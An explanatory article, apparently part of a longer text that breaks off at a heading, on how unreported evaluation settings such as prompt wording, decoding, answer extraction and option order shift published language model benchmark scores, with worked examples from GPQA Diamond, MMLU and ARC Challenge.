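# Underreporting of evaluation configuration in published language model results

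## What a published score depends on

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, with answers, used to measure a language model (a program that responds to text with more text). The result is usually one percentage. Developers publish these percentages when they release a model. Some measure skill, such as answering science questions, and others measure safety, such as how often the model refuses dangerous requests. The benchmark supplies the questions, but whoever runs it must decide how to word the prompt, how long an answer to allow and how to mark it. The evaluation configuration, or "settings", is every choice other than the model and the questions that determines how the test is run and scored. Published papers and model reports often give the percentage and leave out the settings. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards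 agency NIST, described consistent practices for transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

GPQA Diamond is a useful example because few tests are simpler to run. GPQA has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote them so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% right after spending an average of more than half an hour online, and people with or working towards a PhD in the field got 65%. The Diamond subset keeps 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Guessing yields 25%, and each question is worth about half a percentage point.

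### From test question to percentage

A model's score on GPQA Diamond can depend on the order of the answer options. The dataset file gives one right answer and three wrong ones for each question but does not fix their order, so the evaluator has to choose it. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that some evaluation frameworks put the right answer at A by default, and that changing the option order or the position of the right answer moved scores, mostly by more than 5 points.

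A harness is the software that sends questions to the model, collects the outputs and computes the score. It wraps each question in a prompt template, which is fixed text and layout such as an instruction, letters for the options and sometimes a requirement that the reply end with "Answer:" and a letter. Many models also accept a system message, a separate text before the question that sets the model's general role. The prompt may also contain few-shot examples, which are solved questions placed before the real one. A test with five examples is called "5-shot", and a test with none is called "zero-shot". The task list in NVIDIA's *lm-evaluation-harness* includes a 5-shot GPQA Diamond task with chain of thought, meaning that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The blog post *What the hell Is GPQA, anyway?* shows five families of GPQA task in a single library, with and without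 examples and with and without written reasoning.

The model then produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns every possible token i a number zᵢ, and the software draws the next token with probability proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, and at zero the software always chooses the token with the highest zᵢ. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and the bodies they work through, points out that identical requests can produce different outputs even at zero temperature, because providers process requests in batches. Temperature, top-p and top-k (which both rule out unlikely tokens), and the maximum output length are all decoding settings.

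A model's score can depend on the cap on output length. *The Metanym Game* (2026) describes in full a run in which a cap of 2,048 tokens cut off many replies from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. As a result, the harness could find no answer in 103 of 198 replies and counted them all as wrong. The model scored 41% (82 of 198), but it had 86% right among the 95 replies with a readable answer. The evaluators raised the cap to 8,192 tokens and asked the 103 questions again, which left 13 without a readable answer.

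Reasoning effort is how much intermediate thinking a model does before it answers, and many current models let the caller choose it. In the results table of OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public evaluation library, o3-mini scores 67.6% on GPQA at low effort, 74.9% at medium and 77.2% at high. Two published results for GPT-5.1 on the same 198 questions differ by about 21 points. The documentation for Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, another public implementation, reports 65.2% from one pass in December 2025 and lists no reasoning effort. *VeRA* (2026) reports 86.4% at high effort, averaged over five passes. Effort is the most likely cause of the gap, since the lower-scoring run took about two minutes while Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes on the same test, but the two runs may have differed in other settings too.

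A product name does not identify a model exactly, because it can cover several snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions of the model. OpenAI's table lists three snapshots of GPT-4o from 2024, with GPQA scores of 49.9%, 53.1% and 46.0% in order of date. Strictly, the snapshot is part of the model and not the configuration, but a reader given only the product name still cannot tell exactly what was tested. Scores also depend on the provider, the company whose computers run the model. Providers may store the model's numerical weights at lower precision or allow shorter texts. The research group Epoch AI found that the choice of provider was the largest source of variation in results, especially for models with downloadable weights.

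A score also depends on how answers are marked. Answer extraction is the rule that finds the model's final answer in its output. The documentation of AISBench, an evaluation toolkit, gives a typical example, a search for the word "Answer", a colon and a letter, which returns nothing if the text contains no match. Such a search stops at the first match, so a reply that contains "Answer: B" halfway through and ends with "Answer: C" is marked as B. Strict rules can push a weak model's score below chance. Epoch AI reports 15% for Yi-34B-Chat on GPQA Diamond, ten points worse than guessing, because replies in the wrong format get no credit. Some harnesses don't use a written reply. They compute the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question and take the most probable one. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) calls this method the default in common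 evaluation code. When answers are free text, as in many safety tests, evaluators often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output.

Aggregation turns the marks into a percentage. Epoch AI runs most models through GPQA Diamond 16 times and takes the mean. An evaluator could instead use a majority vote over several attempts at each question, or pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If a model gets the gas question right on 60% of attempts, it scores 0.6 on that question under the mean, 1 under a majority vote over very many attempts, and an average of 0.99 (1 − 0.4⁵) under pass@5. Scores for agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, also depend on the scaffold, the software that supplies the tools, memory and steps. According to Epoch AI, the scaffold shifts a coding score by up to 15%.

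### Four libraries, one benchmark name

Epoch AI looked up how four public libraries set up GPQA Diamond. All four ask the same questions and offer the same options.

| Library | Text around the question | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI lm-evaluation-harness | Asks for the correct answer, lists the choices, ends with "Let's think step by step" | None | 0.0 (for models reached over the internet) |
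| OpenAI simple-evals | Asks for step-by-step thinking and a last line of the form "Answer:" plus a letter | Depends on the model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | Question and options first, then a request for the final answer as a letter | None | 1.0 (when run from the command line) |
| Groq openbench | Same last-line rule as simple-evals, without the request for step-by-step thinking | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

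The EleutherAI library has other templates, depending on the task and model type. A paper that names only "GPQA Diamond" could have used the setup in any row of the table, or a different one.

Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, a downloadable OpenAI model, at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Repeated runs of one implementation varied about as much. Much of this variation comes from the small size of the test. One pass over 198 questions at 77% accuracy has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or 3 percentage points. The experiment therefore could not have detected a small effect of prompt or temperature, but it is evidence against a large one, at least for this model.

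Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond on one model from each of eight developers and found no significant difference from the published scores, whatever settings the developers had used. The widest gap was 2.8 points. This is also some reassurance, but the comparison covers only one model per developer and one test, and one of the eight published scores came from a third party.

### The parts of a score

A simple equation helps to keep the sources of variation apart:

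S = model effect + configuration effect + interaction + sampling error

The model effect is how much better or worse a model does than others, averaged over the configurations an evaluator might reasonably choose. The configuration effect is how much a given set of settings raises or lowers scores for all models alike, as a generous answer-extraction rule would. The interaction is the effect a configuration has on a particular model beyond its effect on all models. For example, the 2,048-token cap lowers the score of a model that writes long derivations but doesn't affect a terse one. Sampling error is the part of the score due to chance.

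A score's margin of error depends on which kind of accuracy it is meant to measure. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's 198 questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of benchmark accuracy vary by chance only because the model's replies vary. Estimates of generalized accuracy also depend on which questions happened to be written for the benchmark, so their margin of error is wider. NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

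More questions do not cure a configuration effect. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses a longer equation with separate terms for the question, the prompt wording, the temperature, the model and several of their pairings. In the variance of the final average, the part due to questions is divided by the number of questions N, and the part due to prompt wording by the number of wordings V:

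variance of the average = (question variance)/N + (prompt variance)/V + further terms

With only one prompt (V = 1), increasing N does not reduce the prompt variance, but it does shrink the usual margin of error, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The size of each variance term differs a lot between tests. Messing attributes 2.7% of the variance to prompt terms on MMLU, a general-knowledge multiple-choice test, while the choice of judge model accounts for 43.8% on the safety benchmark AILuminate.

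Now subtract the score of model B under configuration d from that of model A under configuration c:

S(A,c) − S(B,d) = difference in model effects + difference in configuration effects + difference in interactions + difference in sampling errors

If c and d are the same configuration, the configuration effects cancel, but the interactions between model and configuration do not. Parupudi tested 12 downloadable models on 3,679 questions under 26 ordinary configurations, and Mixtral 8x7B ranked eleventh under the reference configuration and first under another. In safety testing, *SafetyRepro* (2026) found that the interaction was the largest source of variance on *ToxiGen*, a toxic-language test, though it covered only three models, all of which scored near the top of the scale. For agents, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates that the interaction between model and scaffold on a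 particular benchmark has a standard deviation of 0.55, about the same as the 0.52 for how a model's standing varies across benchmarks. Both estimates have wide intervals.

### Faults that look similar

Three other faults can make a score misleading even when the record of the run omits no settings.

A developer may run many variants and publish only the best. Suppose five runs of one model have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the five will on average score about 3.5 points above the model's true average, and a full account of that run's settings would not reveal this. Test questions may also have leaked into the training data (contamination), which raises the model's score without necessarily improving its ability on new questions. Epoch AI warns of this for its own results. A test may also measure the wrong thing, and publishing all its settings would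 not fix that. NIST gives the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests on accuracy at answering maths problems.

The faults can overlap in practice, most easily when someone tries several configurations and publishes only the most flattering result. Fixing this requires a list of all the runs, since the settings for the best run alone aren't enough.

### Reproducible and comparable

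A result is reproducible if someone else could obtain it by rerunning the test from what the evaluator published. Two results are comparable if any difference between them can come only from the models or chance, not from the settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checks for the two separately. For reproducibility, it requires only the temperature and maximum output length, plus the harness, plan and limits for agent tests, and does not require the prompt template.

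Two scores can each be reproducible but not comparable with each other. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* page specifies all 198 questions, a temperature of 0.6, five attempts per question and a fixed option order computed from the question text. Epoch AI publishes its code for the same benchmark and uses each model's default temperature, an empty system message and, for most models, 16 runs. An outsider could repeat either procedure closely. But if Liquid AI's score for one model is four points higher than Epoch AI's score for another, part of the difference may come from the settings.

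Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with consistent settings across models, which makes the scores comparable with each other. However, it shows the models' work on only ten public questions, and outsiders cannot repeat the full test. NIST accepts the same tradeoff in a program it announced in July 2026, which tests volunteers' models on data that their developers cannot see.

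Scores can be comparable even when some settings differ between models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators always to use the same scoring method, but to let prompts and other generation settings vary when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. A model's score on a prompt that suits it badly is poor evidence of what it can do.

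### The argument from missing settings

The case for treating published safety comparisons with suspicion rests on four premises:

1. Settings move scores by enough to matter.
2. Published reports omit the settings.
3. Readers cannot recover the omitted settings, or put a bound on their effect.
4. So differences between published safety results cannot be credited to the models.

The effect of a setting matters if it is large relative to the score gaps that people draw conclusions from. A three-point effect could change which of two models scores higher if they are two points apart, but not if they are 30 points apart. Omitted settings can be counted directly, and Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the public results they collected lacked at least one of their minimum fields.

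A reader who cannot find a setting may still know how much it could have changed the score. Epoch AI could not find all the settings it needed when it tested the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. The published GPQA Diamond score was 65%, but Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3. Epoch AI suspected that the settings caused the gap, but said the exact cause was hard to find because those who run benchmarks often do not report the prompt and temperature. OpenAI's table also lists the prompt as "unknown" for ten models from other developers.

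The fourth premise states the conclusion and extends the argument from skill to safety. A safety test returns measured safety, the score under a given configuration, which is distinct from how safe the model is. If two reports omit their configurations and nobody can bound the effect of those configurations, then under the equation, the whole difference between the two scores could come from the configurations.

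## How prompt wording and example questions move a score

Researchers have tested how the prompt affects scores more thoroughly than they have tested any other setting. They have varied its wording, its layout and the solved examples before the question. Studies from 2021 to 2024 found very large effects on models that are now old. Results for newer models are mixed and depend on what the researchers changed.

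### Why the same question can get a different answer

The example below shows one question in two formats. The task is to decide which kind of stereotype (gender, profession, race or religion) a short passage involves. The passage is invented, but the formats come from a real experiment.

```
passage:My neighbour is a librarian, so she must be quiet.
 answer:
```

```
passage My neighbour is a librarian, so she must be quiet.
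 answer 
```

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports that removing two colons from a prompt raised a model's score on one task from 4.3% to 82.6%. The model was LLaMA-2-7B, a small downloadable model from Meta, and both versions of the prompt included one solved example. Guessing would score about 25%.

A person reads past the colon, but a language model computes its answer from every token in the prompt. Punctuation and spacing also affect how the software cuts text into tokens, so two prompts that mean the same to a reader can reach the model as quite different sequences. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, studied what happens next. Let h₀ and h₁ be the lists of numbers that represent two such prompts inside the model, and let y be the correct next token. Then, approximately,

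|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖gradient of log p(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The gradient measures how steeply the probability responds to a change in the representation, and the last term is the distance between the two prompts. Liu and Chu found that this distance grows through the layers, in Llama-3.2-3B from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. If it shrank towards zero, the two answers would have to agree. A loose bound allows the answers to differ but doesn't force them to. However, when Liu and Chu set the distance to zero at a chosen layer, the sensitivity fell. None of their models had more than 4 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to large ones.

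A second cause is the model's familiarity with certain wordings from training. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which models did better on instructions they had seen in training than on new paraphrases of them.

Models also favour certain answers whatever the question. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, favoured answers that were frequent in the examples, answers near the end of the prompt, and words common in ordinary text. When GPT-3 sorted film reviews, three positive examples followed by one negative example led it to answer "negative" nearly 90% of the time. On a test with 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

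Zhao and colleagues measured the model's bias toward one answer by putting "N/A" where the review should go. After one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8% for this input. Their correction divides each answer's probability by its probability for "N/A". A review that the model rates 60% positive then counts as negative, because 0.60/0.618 is 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 is 1.05. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. Even under a bad prompt, the model could often tell positive reviews from negative ones, but the prompt had shifted the cutoff between them.

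The order of multiple-choice options can also change a score. Messing cites a 2024 study in which small changes to that order moved models by up to eight places in an MMLU ranking.

### Large effects in older models

Four examples can be arranged in 24 orders. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 on the film-review task with versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, no better than guessing. Zhao and colleagues found a similar range for a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, from 54.3% to 93.4%, and the variation persisted with 16 examples.

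No order of the examples was good for every model. With one order, the largest GPT-2 scored 88.7% and the next size down scored 51.6%. Across orders, the scores of the 2.7-billion- and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. Giving every model the same examples in the same order is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair, since that order may happen to suit one of them.

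On easy tasks, larger models scored higher and their scores varied less. On film reviews, the largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, against 78.0% and 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter version. But when the task was to separate subjective from objective sentences, the largest model's standard deviation was still 7.3 points. *Order Matters* (2025) also found it difficult to identify orders that work well everywhere.

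Sclar and colleagues kept the examples and their order fixed and changed only the separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering. They drew ten plausible formats for each of 53 tasks and recorded the spread between the best and worst scores. The median spread was 7.5 points. The largest difference they report for LLaMA-2-13B is 76 points. In a search through 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

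The spread between the best and worst formats overstates the likely gap between two evaluators who each pick one format. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of ten formats differ by about 3.1 standard deviations on average, while two formats picked at random differ by about 1.1. A spread of 7.5 points therefore means the two evaluators' scores would typically differ by a little under 3 points, which can still reverse a close comparison. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model led by at least 2 points under a different format.

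The direction of the effect was also hard to predict. Sclar and colleagues took chains of three formats, each one small edit from the next, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did so about a third of the time, the rate expected if the scores were in random order. A reader who knew roughly what an unpublished format looked like would therefore still not know whether it raised or lowered the score.

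Mizrahi and colleagues changed the wording of the instruction. They used GPT-3.5 to write paraphrases, removed the bad ones by hand, and kept about 240 per task on one benchmark and 175 on another. In all, the study covered 20 models and 39 tasks. To measure how well the paraphrases agreed about which models were best, they used Kendall's W:

W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of paraphrases, n is the number of models ranked under each one, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks, and R̄ is the average of those sums. W is 1 if every paraphrase gives the same ranking and approaches 0 as the rankings agree less. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on simple language tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on harder reasoning tasks. On one reasoning task, the model T0pp came first under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of one version of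 Google's Flan-T5 by 28% on average and raised that of a larger version by 46%.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise. Each paraphrase was tested on only 100 questions, so its score has a standard error of up to 5 points, and the T0pp example comes from the pair of paraphrases that disagreed most. Even so, the differences between paraphrases were statistically significant on 21 of 25 tasks.

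### The character between examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 symbols as the separator between few-shot examples and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. They could put any of these models in first place by choosing the separator. On a test of common sense, the gap was larger for Llama-3.1-70B (40 points) than for Llama-3.1-8B (29.1 points).

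GPT-4o had the widest gap on MMLU, scoring 78.6% with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with "?". But its average over all 30 symbols was 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, which puts the question mark score about four standard deviations below average. Few evaluators would separate examples with question marks, and a line break, the obvious choice, was among the best separators overall. Stating in the prompt which separator it uses also helped, adding 14.2 points to Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that models given hundreds of examples become much less sensitive to the order of those examples.

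### Typos, padding and paraphrase in newer models

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, whose latest revision dates from October 2026, tested two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and six downloadable ones. They made four kinds of change to the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA:

- Word-level damage: typos, split or merged words, missing minor words and stray spaces. By default, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo.
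- Padding: five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text.
- Added text: a persona for the model, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrase: a rewrite of the question by GPT-4o, with new words, new sentence structure or no fixed rule.

A judge model rated 99.8% of 2,400 word-damaged questions as keeping the information needed to answer them. The table shows how many points each model lost under the worst change of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks. Brackets show 95% intervals from resampling the benchmarks.

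| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level damage | 6.5 (4.2 to 10.1) | 9.3 (4.1 to 17.2) | 9.4 (5.0 to 17.2) |
| Padding | 1.9 (0.2 to 4.8) | 0.8 (0.0 to 10.9) | 21.6 (15.1 to 28.5) |
| Added text | 1.6 (0.3 to 4.5) | 4.8 (0.6 to 11.6) | 14.8 (9.1 to 20.3) |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 (0.0 to 1.5) | 5.7 (0.7 to 12.4) | 0.0 (0.0 to 1.1) |

The word-level damage in the top row has little to do with underreporting, because laboratories that run MMLU start from the same clean questions and don't add typos. It shows how a model copes with careless users. Padding, personas and template wording are more relevant because evaluators choose them and often don't publish them. Paraphrase belongs with these settings, although Romanou and colleagues reworded the question itself, while an evaluator would more often reword the instruction around it.

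Claude Opus 4.5 looks steady if the top row is excluded. Its largest remaining loss was 1.9 points, from quotation marks, and padding with spaces or line breaks raised its score by 1.5 and 1.0 points. GPT-5's results are harder to interpret. All three styles of paraphrase lowered its score by between 4.6 and 5.7 points, a persona lowered it by 4.0, and even spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.7. These losses are similar even though the changes are very different, so they might have a common cause in how the runs were made, but one run per variant isn't enough to tell. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, which is not how a developer would measure its best performance.

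Surrounding the text with quotation marks halved Llama 3.1 8B's score. With few-shot examples added, the same change lowered the score to 10.7%, well below guessing. A score that low suggests the harness could not parse many of the replies, and *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) raises the wider possibility that prompt sensitivity is partly an artefact of scoring.

Romanou and colleagues also report that changes to the prompt account for up to half of a model's "performance variance". Let Y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly under a given variant of the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of Y has two parts:

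Var(Y) = variance between questions of the average result + average over questions of the variance between variants

A question adds nothing to the second part if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and adds the most if the model gets it right under half the variants. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total. It was about half for most of the downloadable models and a little over a quarter for the two commercial ones.

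A model can have a high brittleness score even if its benchmark score barely moves. Suppose a model always gets 90 of 100 questions right, always gets 5 wrong, and gets the other 5 right under half the prompt variants. The total variance is 0.925 × 0.075, or 0.069, and the prompt accounts for 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.0125, which is 18% of it. If different questions flip under different variants, the model still scores close to 92.5% every time. With a single run per variant, the measured share is also an upper limit, because it includes any answers that would have changed on a rerun of the same prompt.

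In the most quoted result, one change to the prompt altered the order of the six downloadable models in 63% of cases. This figure leaves out Claude and GPT-5, includes typos among the prompt changes, and counts a swap between two neighbours as a change in order. Swapping one neighbouring pair among six models gives a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original order. Without few-shot examples, paraphrases averaged 0.84 to 0.89, equivalent to two or three such swaps. Line-break padding, which few papers would mention, gave 0.63, a much larger reordering.

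Written reasoning gave Claude Opus 4.5 little protection from damaged questions. Its accuracy fell by 2.4 points with reasoning and 2.8 points without it.

### Where the effect is small, and where it isn't

The tests closest to the choices evaluators actually make have found small effects. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond and found that the choice of prompt and temperature made no significant difference. It concludes that the prompt now typically matters little for reasoning models on simple benchmarks, though it once mattered more. Messing tried four prompt wordings on MMLU and got accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%.

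These results are compatible with the high brittleness scores on the same two benchmarks. In Messing's results, prompt terms account for 2.7% of the variance in the average score, where flips on individual questions largely cancel out, while the brittleness score counts every flip. His prompts also varied less because he requires all variants to keep the same answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. His result therefore covers ordinary rewording but not a change from a bare letter to a written-out answer.

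Small downloadable models remain sensitive to the prompt, especially to padding and the layout of few-shot examples. Some models that answer without reasoning first are also sensitive, as GPT-4o's separator results show. Prompt changes can move scores on free-response tests too. Padding cut Qwen3-32B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 65% to 20%, while Llama 3.3 70B lost less than 5 points. On a coding test, split words in the prompt reappeared in the models' code as fragments like "numbe r", which do not run. Epoch AI warns that the prompt can still have a large effect on agents, whose scaffolds supply long instructions along with the tools.

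For a current reasoning model on a multiple-choice test, an unpublished prompt wording could plausibly explain a gap of a point or two but is unlikely to explain a gap of ten. The direct evidence for this is thin, since it comes mainly from one model on one small test. For a small model on a 5-shot test, the prompt's layout alone could cause a ten-point gap.

### Gemini and GPT-4 on MMLU

In December 2023, Google's page for its new Gemini models compared Gemini Ultra's 90.0% on MMLU with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Google labelled the GPT-4 figure "5-shot" and noted that the two evaluations used different prompting techniques. Even these partial details let readers see that prompting may account for some of the gap.

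In Google's method, described in the technical report *Gemini* (2023), the model writes 32 chains of reasoning for each question. If enough of them agree, the harness takes the majority answer. Otherwise, it takes the model's single most probable answer. Google tuned the required level of agreement separately for each model on validation questions. The report also gives GPT-4's results under the same method. *Gemini vs. GPT4*, posted by patrickvonplaten on the Hugging Face forum, lists the developers' own 5-shot figures side by side.

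| MMLU setup | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Single most probable answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 chains with the agreement rule | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Google's headline gave Gemini a lead of 3.6 points by comparing its 32-chain score with GPT-4's 5-shot score. With matching setups, Gemini trailed by 2.7 points at 5-shot and led by 2.7 points with 32 chains. Most of Gemini's gain came from the agreement rule, since 32 chains without the rule raised its score only to 85.0%. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that Gemini led under only one of the two prompting methods. It also reported that Microsoft raised GPT-4's score to 90.10% about a week after the launch, using a more elaborate prompting method of its own.

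Readers could catch the mismatch because Google had published the number of examples and samples. They could not check the wording because, according to Mizrahi and colleagues, neither the Gemini report nor the GPT-4 report disclosed its instruction templates. Scores can also differ when the number of examples is the same. Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) point out in *GardenBench* that outside researchers measured 65.22% on MMLU for Gemini Pro, a smaller model, while Google had reported 71.8%, with both figures labeled "5-shot". One possible reason, according to The Decoder's *Google Gemini Pro falls behind free ChatGPT, says study*, is that Google's safety filters blocked some answers, which the researchers counted as wrong.

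## How answer extraction and grading move a score

A harness must decide whether each reply is right, but a right answer can take many forms, such as "one half", "0.5" and "2/4". Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, call this the Key Problem of evaluation, because the best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are also what is being tested. Evaluators usually work around this problem by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, searching the reply for a pattern or asking a judge model. For mathematics, they can also use algebra software to check whether the reply equals the answer key, so that x(x + 1) matches x² + x.

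### One reply under five rules

Suppose a question asks for the charge on a 2-farad capacitor at 1.5 volts. The options are (A) 0.75 C, (B) 3 C, (C) 3.5 C and (D) 6 C, where the C after each number stands for coulombs, the unit of charge. The right option is B. A model replies:

```
Dividing would give (A), but charge is capacitance times voltage.
2 × 1.5 = 3, so the answer is \boxed{3\text{ C}}.
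```

The "\boxed" command comes from mathematical typesetting, and many models put it around a final answer.

| Rule | What it finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Search for "Answer:" and a letter | Nothing | Wrong |
| Last option letter in brackets | A | Wrong |
| Last capital from A to D that stands alone | C, the unit | Wrong |
| Symbolic check of the boxed text against "3 C" | Two equal quantities | Right |
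| Competent judge model | A reply that matches option B | Right |

If C had been the right option, the third rule would have given credit for a reply that contradicts that answer. Scoring by option probabilities could mark the item right or wrong, since that method doesn't use the reply.

The reply is invented, but *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar real one from Qwen3-32B, a downloadable reasoning model that also boxed the text of an option instead of its letter. The researchers applied five pattern rules to that reply. One found nothing, one took an answer from the middle of the model's reasoning, one returned the option's text, one returned the right letter, and one returned the unit "C".

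### Comparing option probabilities

A harness can compare the probabilities of the four letters or of the four full answers. A full answer usually has several tokens, and its probability is the product of theirs, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Some harnesses correct for this by averaging the logarithms over the n tokens:

score = (1/n) Σ log p(token | question and earlier tokens)

A two-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.3 has a total probability of 0.09, while a five-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a total of about 0.03. The short answer therefore scores higher unless the scores are corrected for length, in which case the long answer does, because its tokens are each more probable.

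In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences between three implementations of the test. The original code from MMLU's creators compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D. HELM, Stanford's evaluation library, took the model's most probable next token from its whole vocabulary, so a stray word like "Zygote" counted as wrong even if the right letter came second. The EleutherAI harness behind the leaderboard compared the probabilities of the full answers, letter and text together.

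| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by 7.8 points under the original MMLU code and trailed it by 3.9 under the EleutherAI harness. No fixed correction could convert one set of scores into the other, because switching from the original code to the harness raised GPT-NeoX-20B's score by about 7 points and lowered LLaMA-65B's by about 15. "5-shot MMLU" describes every number in the table, since all three implementations put five examples in the prompt. Their prompts differed slightly, for instance in whether they named the subject, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap. Contributors to the EleutherAI harness later rewrote its MMLU test to match the original,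 so a score from the harness also depends on which version was used.

### ARC Challenge and the missing options

Whether the model sees the answer options together makes a larger difference to scores on ARC Challenge, and this difference went unreported for longer. ARC Challenge is a set of school science questions, nearly all with four options. Some evaluators show the model all the options in the prompt. Others leave them out and measure how probable each answer is as a continuation of the question alone. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) points out that the second setup makes some questions close to unanswerable. For example, if a question asks which item has the greatest mass, "puppy" is correct when the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not when one of them is an elephant. GPT-4o classified 31% of the questions as needing this kind of comparison. Llama 3.1 70B scored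 64% when the options were scored separately and 93% when it saw them together.

Developers rarely or never said in their reports which setup they had used, so Borchmann ran the models with both setups and assigned each published score to the one that gave the closer result.

| Model | Published | Options scored separately | Options shown together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 57.4% | 57.4% | 79.6% |
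| Llama 3 70B | 92.9% | 64.2% | 91.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.7% | 59.9% | 83.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.3% | 70.7% | 91.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 65.8% | 90.0% |

Llama's published scores rose 35.5 points between versions 2 and 3. Under a constant setup, the gain was 6.8 or 11.7 points, so at least two thirds of the apparent progress came from the change of setup.

Readers can sometimes recover an omitted setting in this way, but only when its effect is very large. The two setups differ by about 20 points or more for most of these models, so a published score is usually clearly closer to one setup's result. Gemma 2's score is 5.6 points from its nearest match, a gap too large to identify a setting that changes scores by only 3 points. The inference also applies to only one published score at a time. Biderman and colleagues concluded that Mixtral 8x7B's developer had shown the options together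 for a different published ARC score, which used 25 examples in the prompt.

Showing the options does not help every model. In tests by Biderman and colleagues, it raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% but lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing.

The evaluation setup has also influenced claims about what models lack. Researchers had cited the gap between human and model scores on SIQA, a test about social situations, as evidence that models might lack social intelligence. Borchmann found that showing the model the answer options raised Llama 3.1 70B's score by 24 points. With the options shown, the best models scored within 5 points of people.

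### Probabilities against written answers in current models

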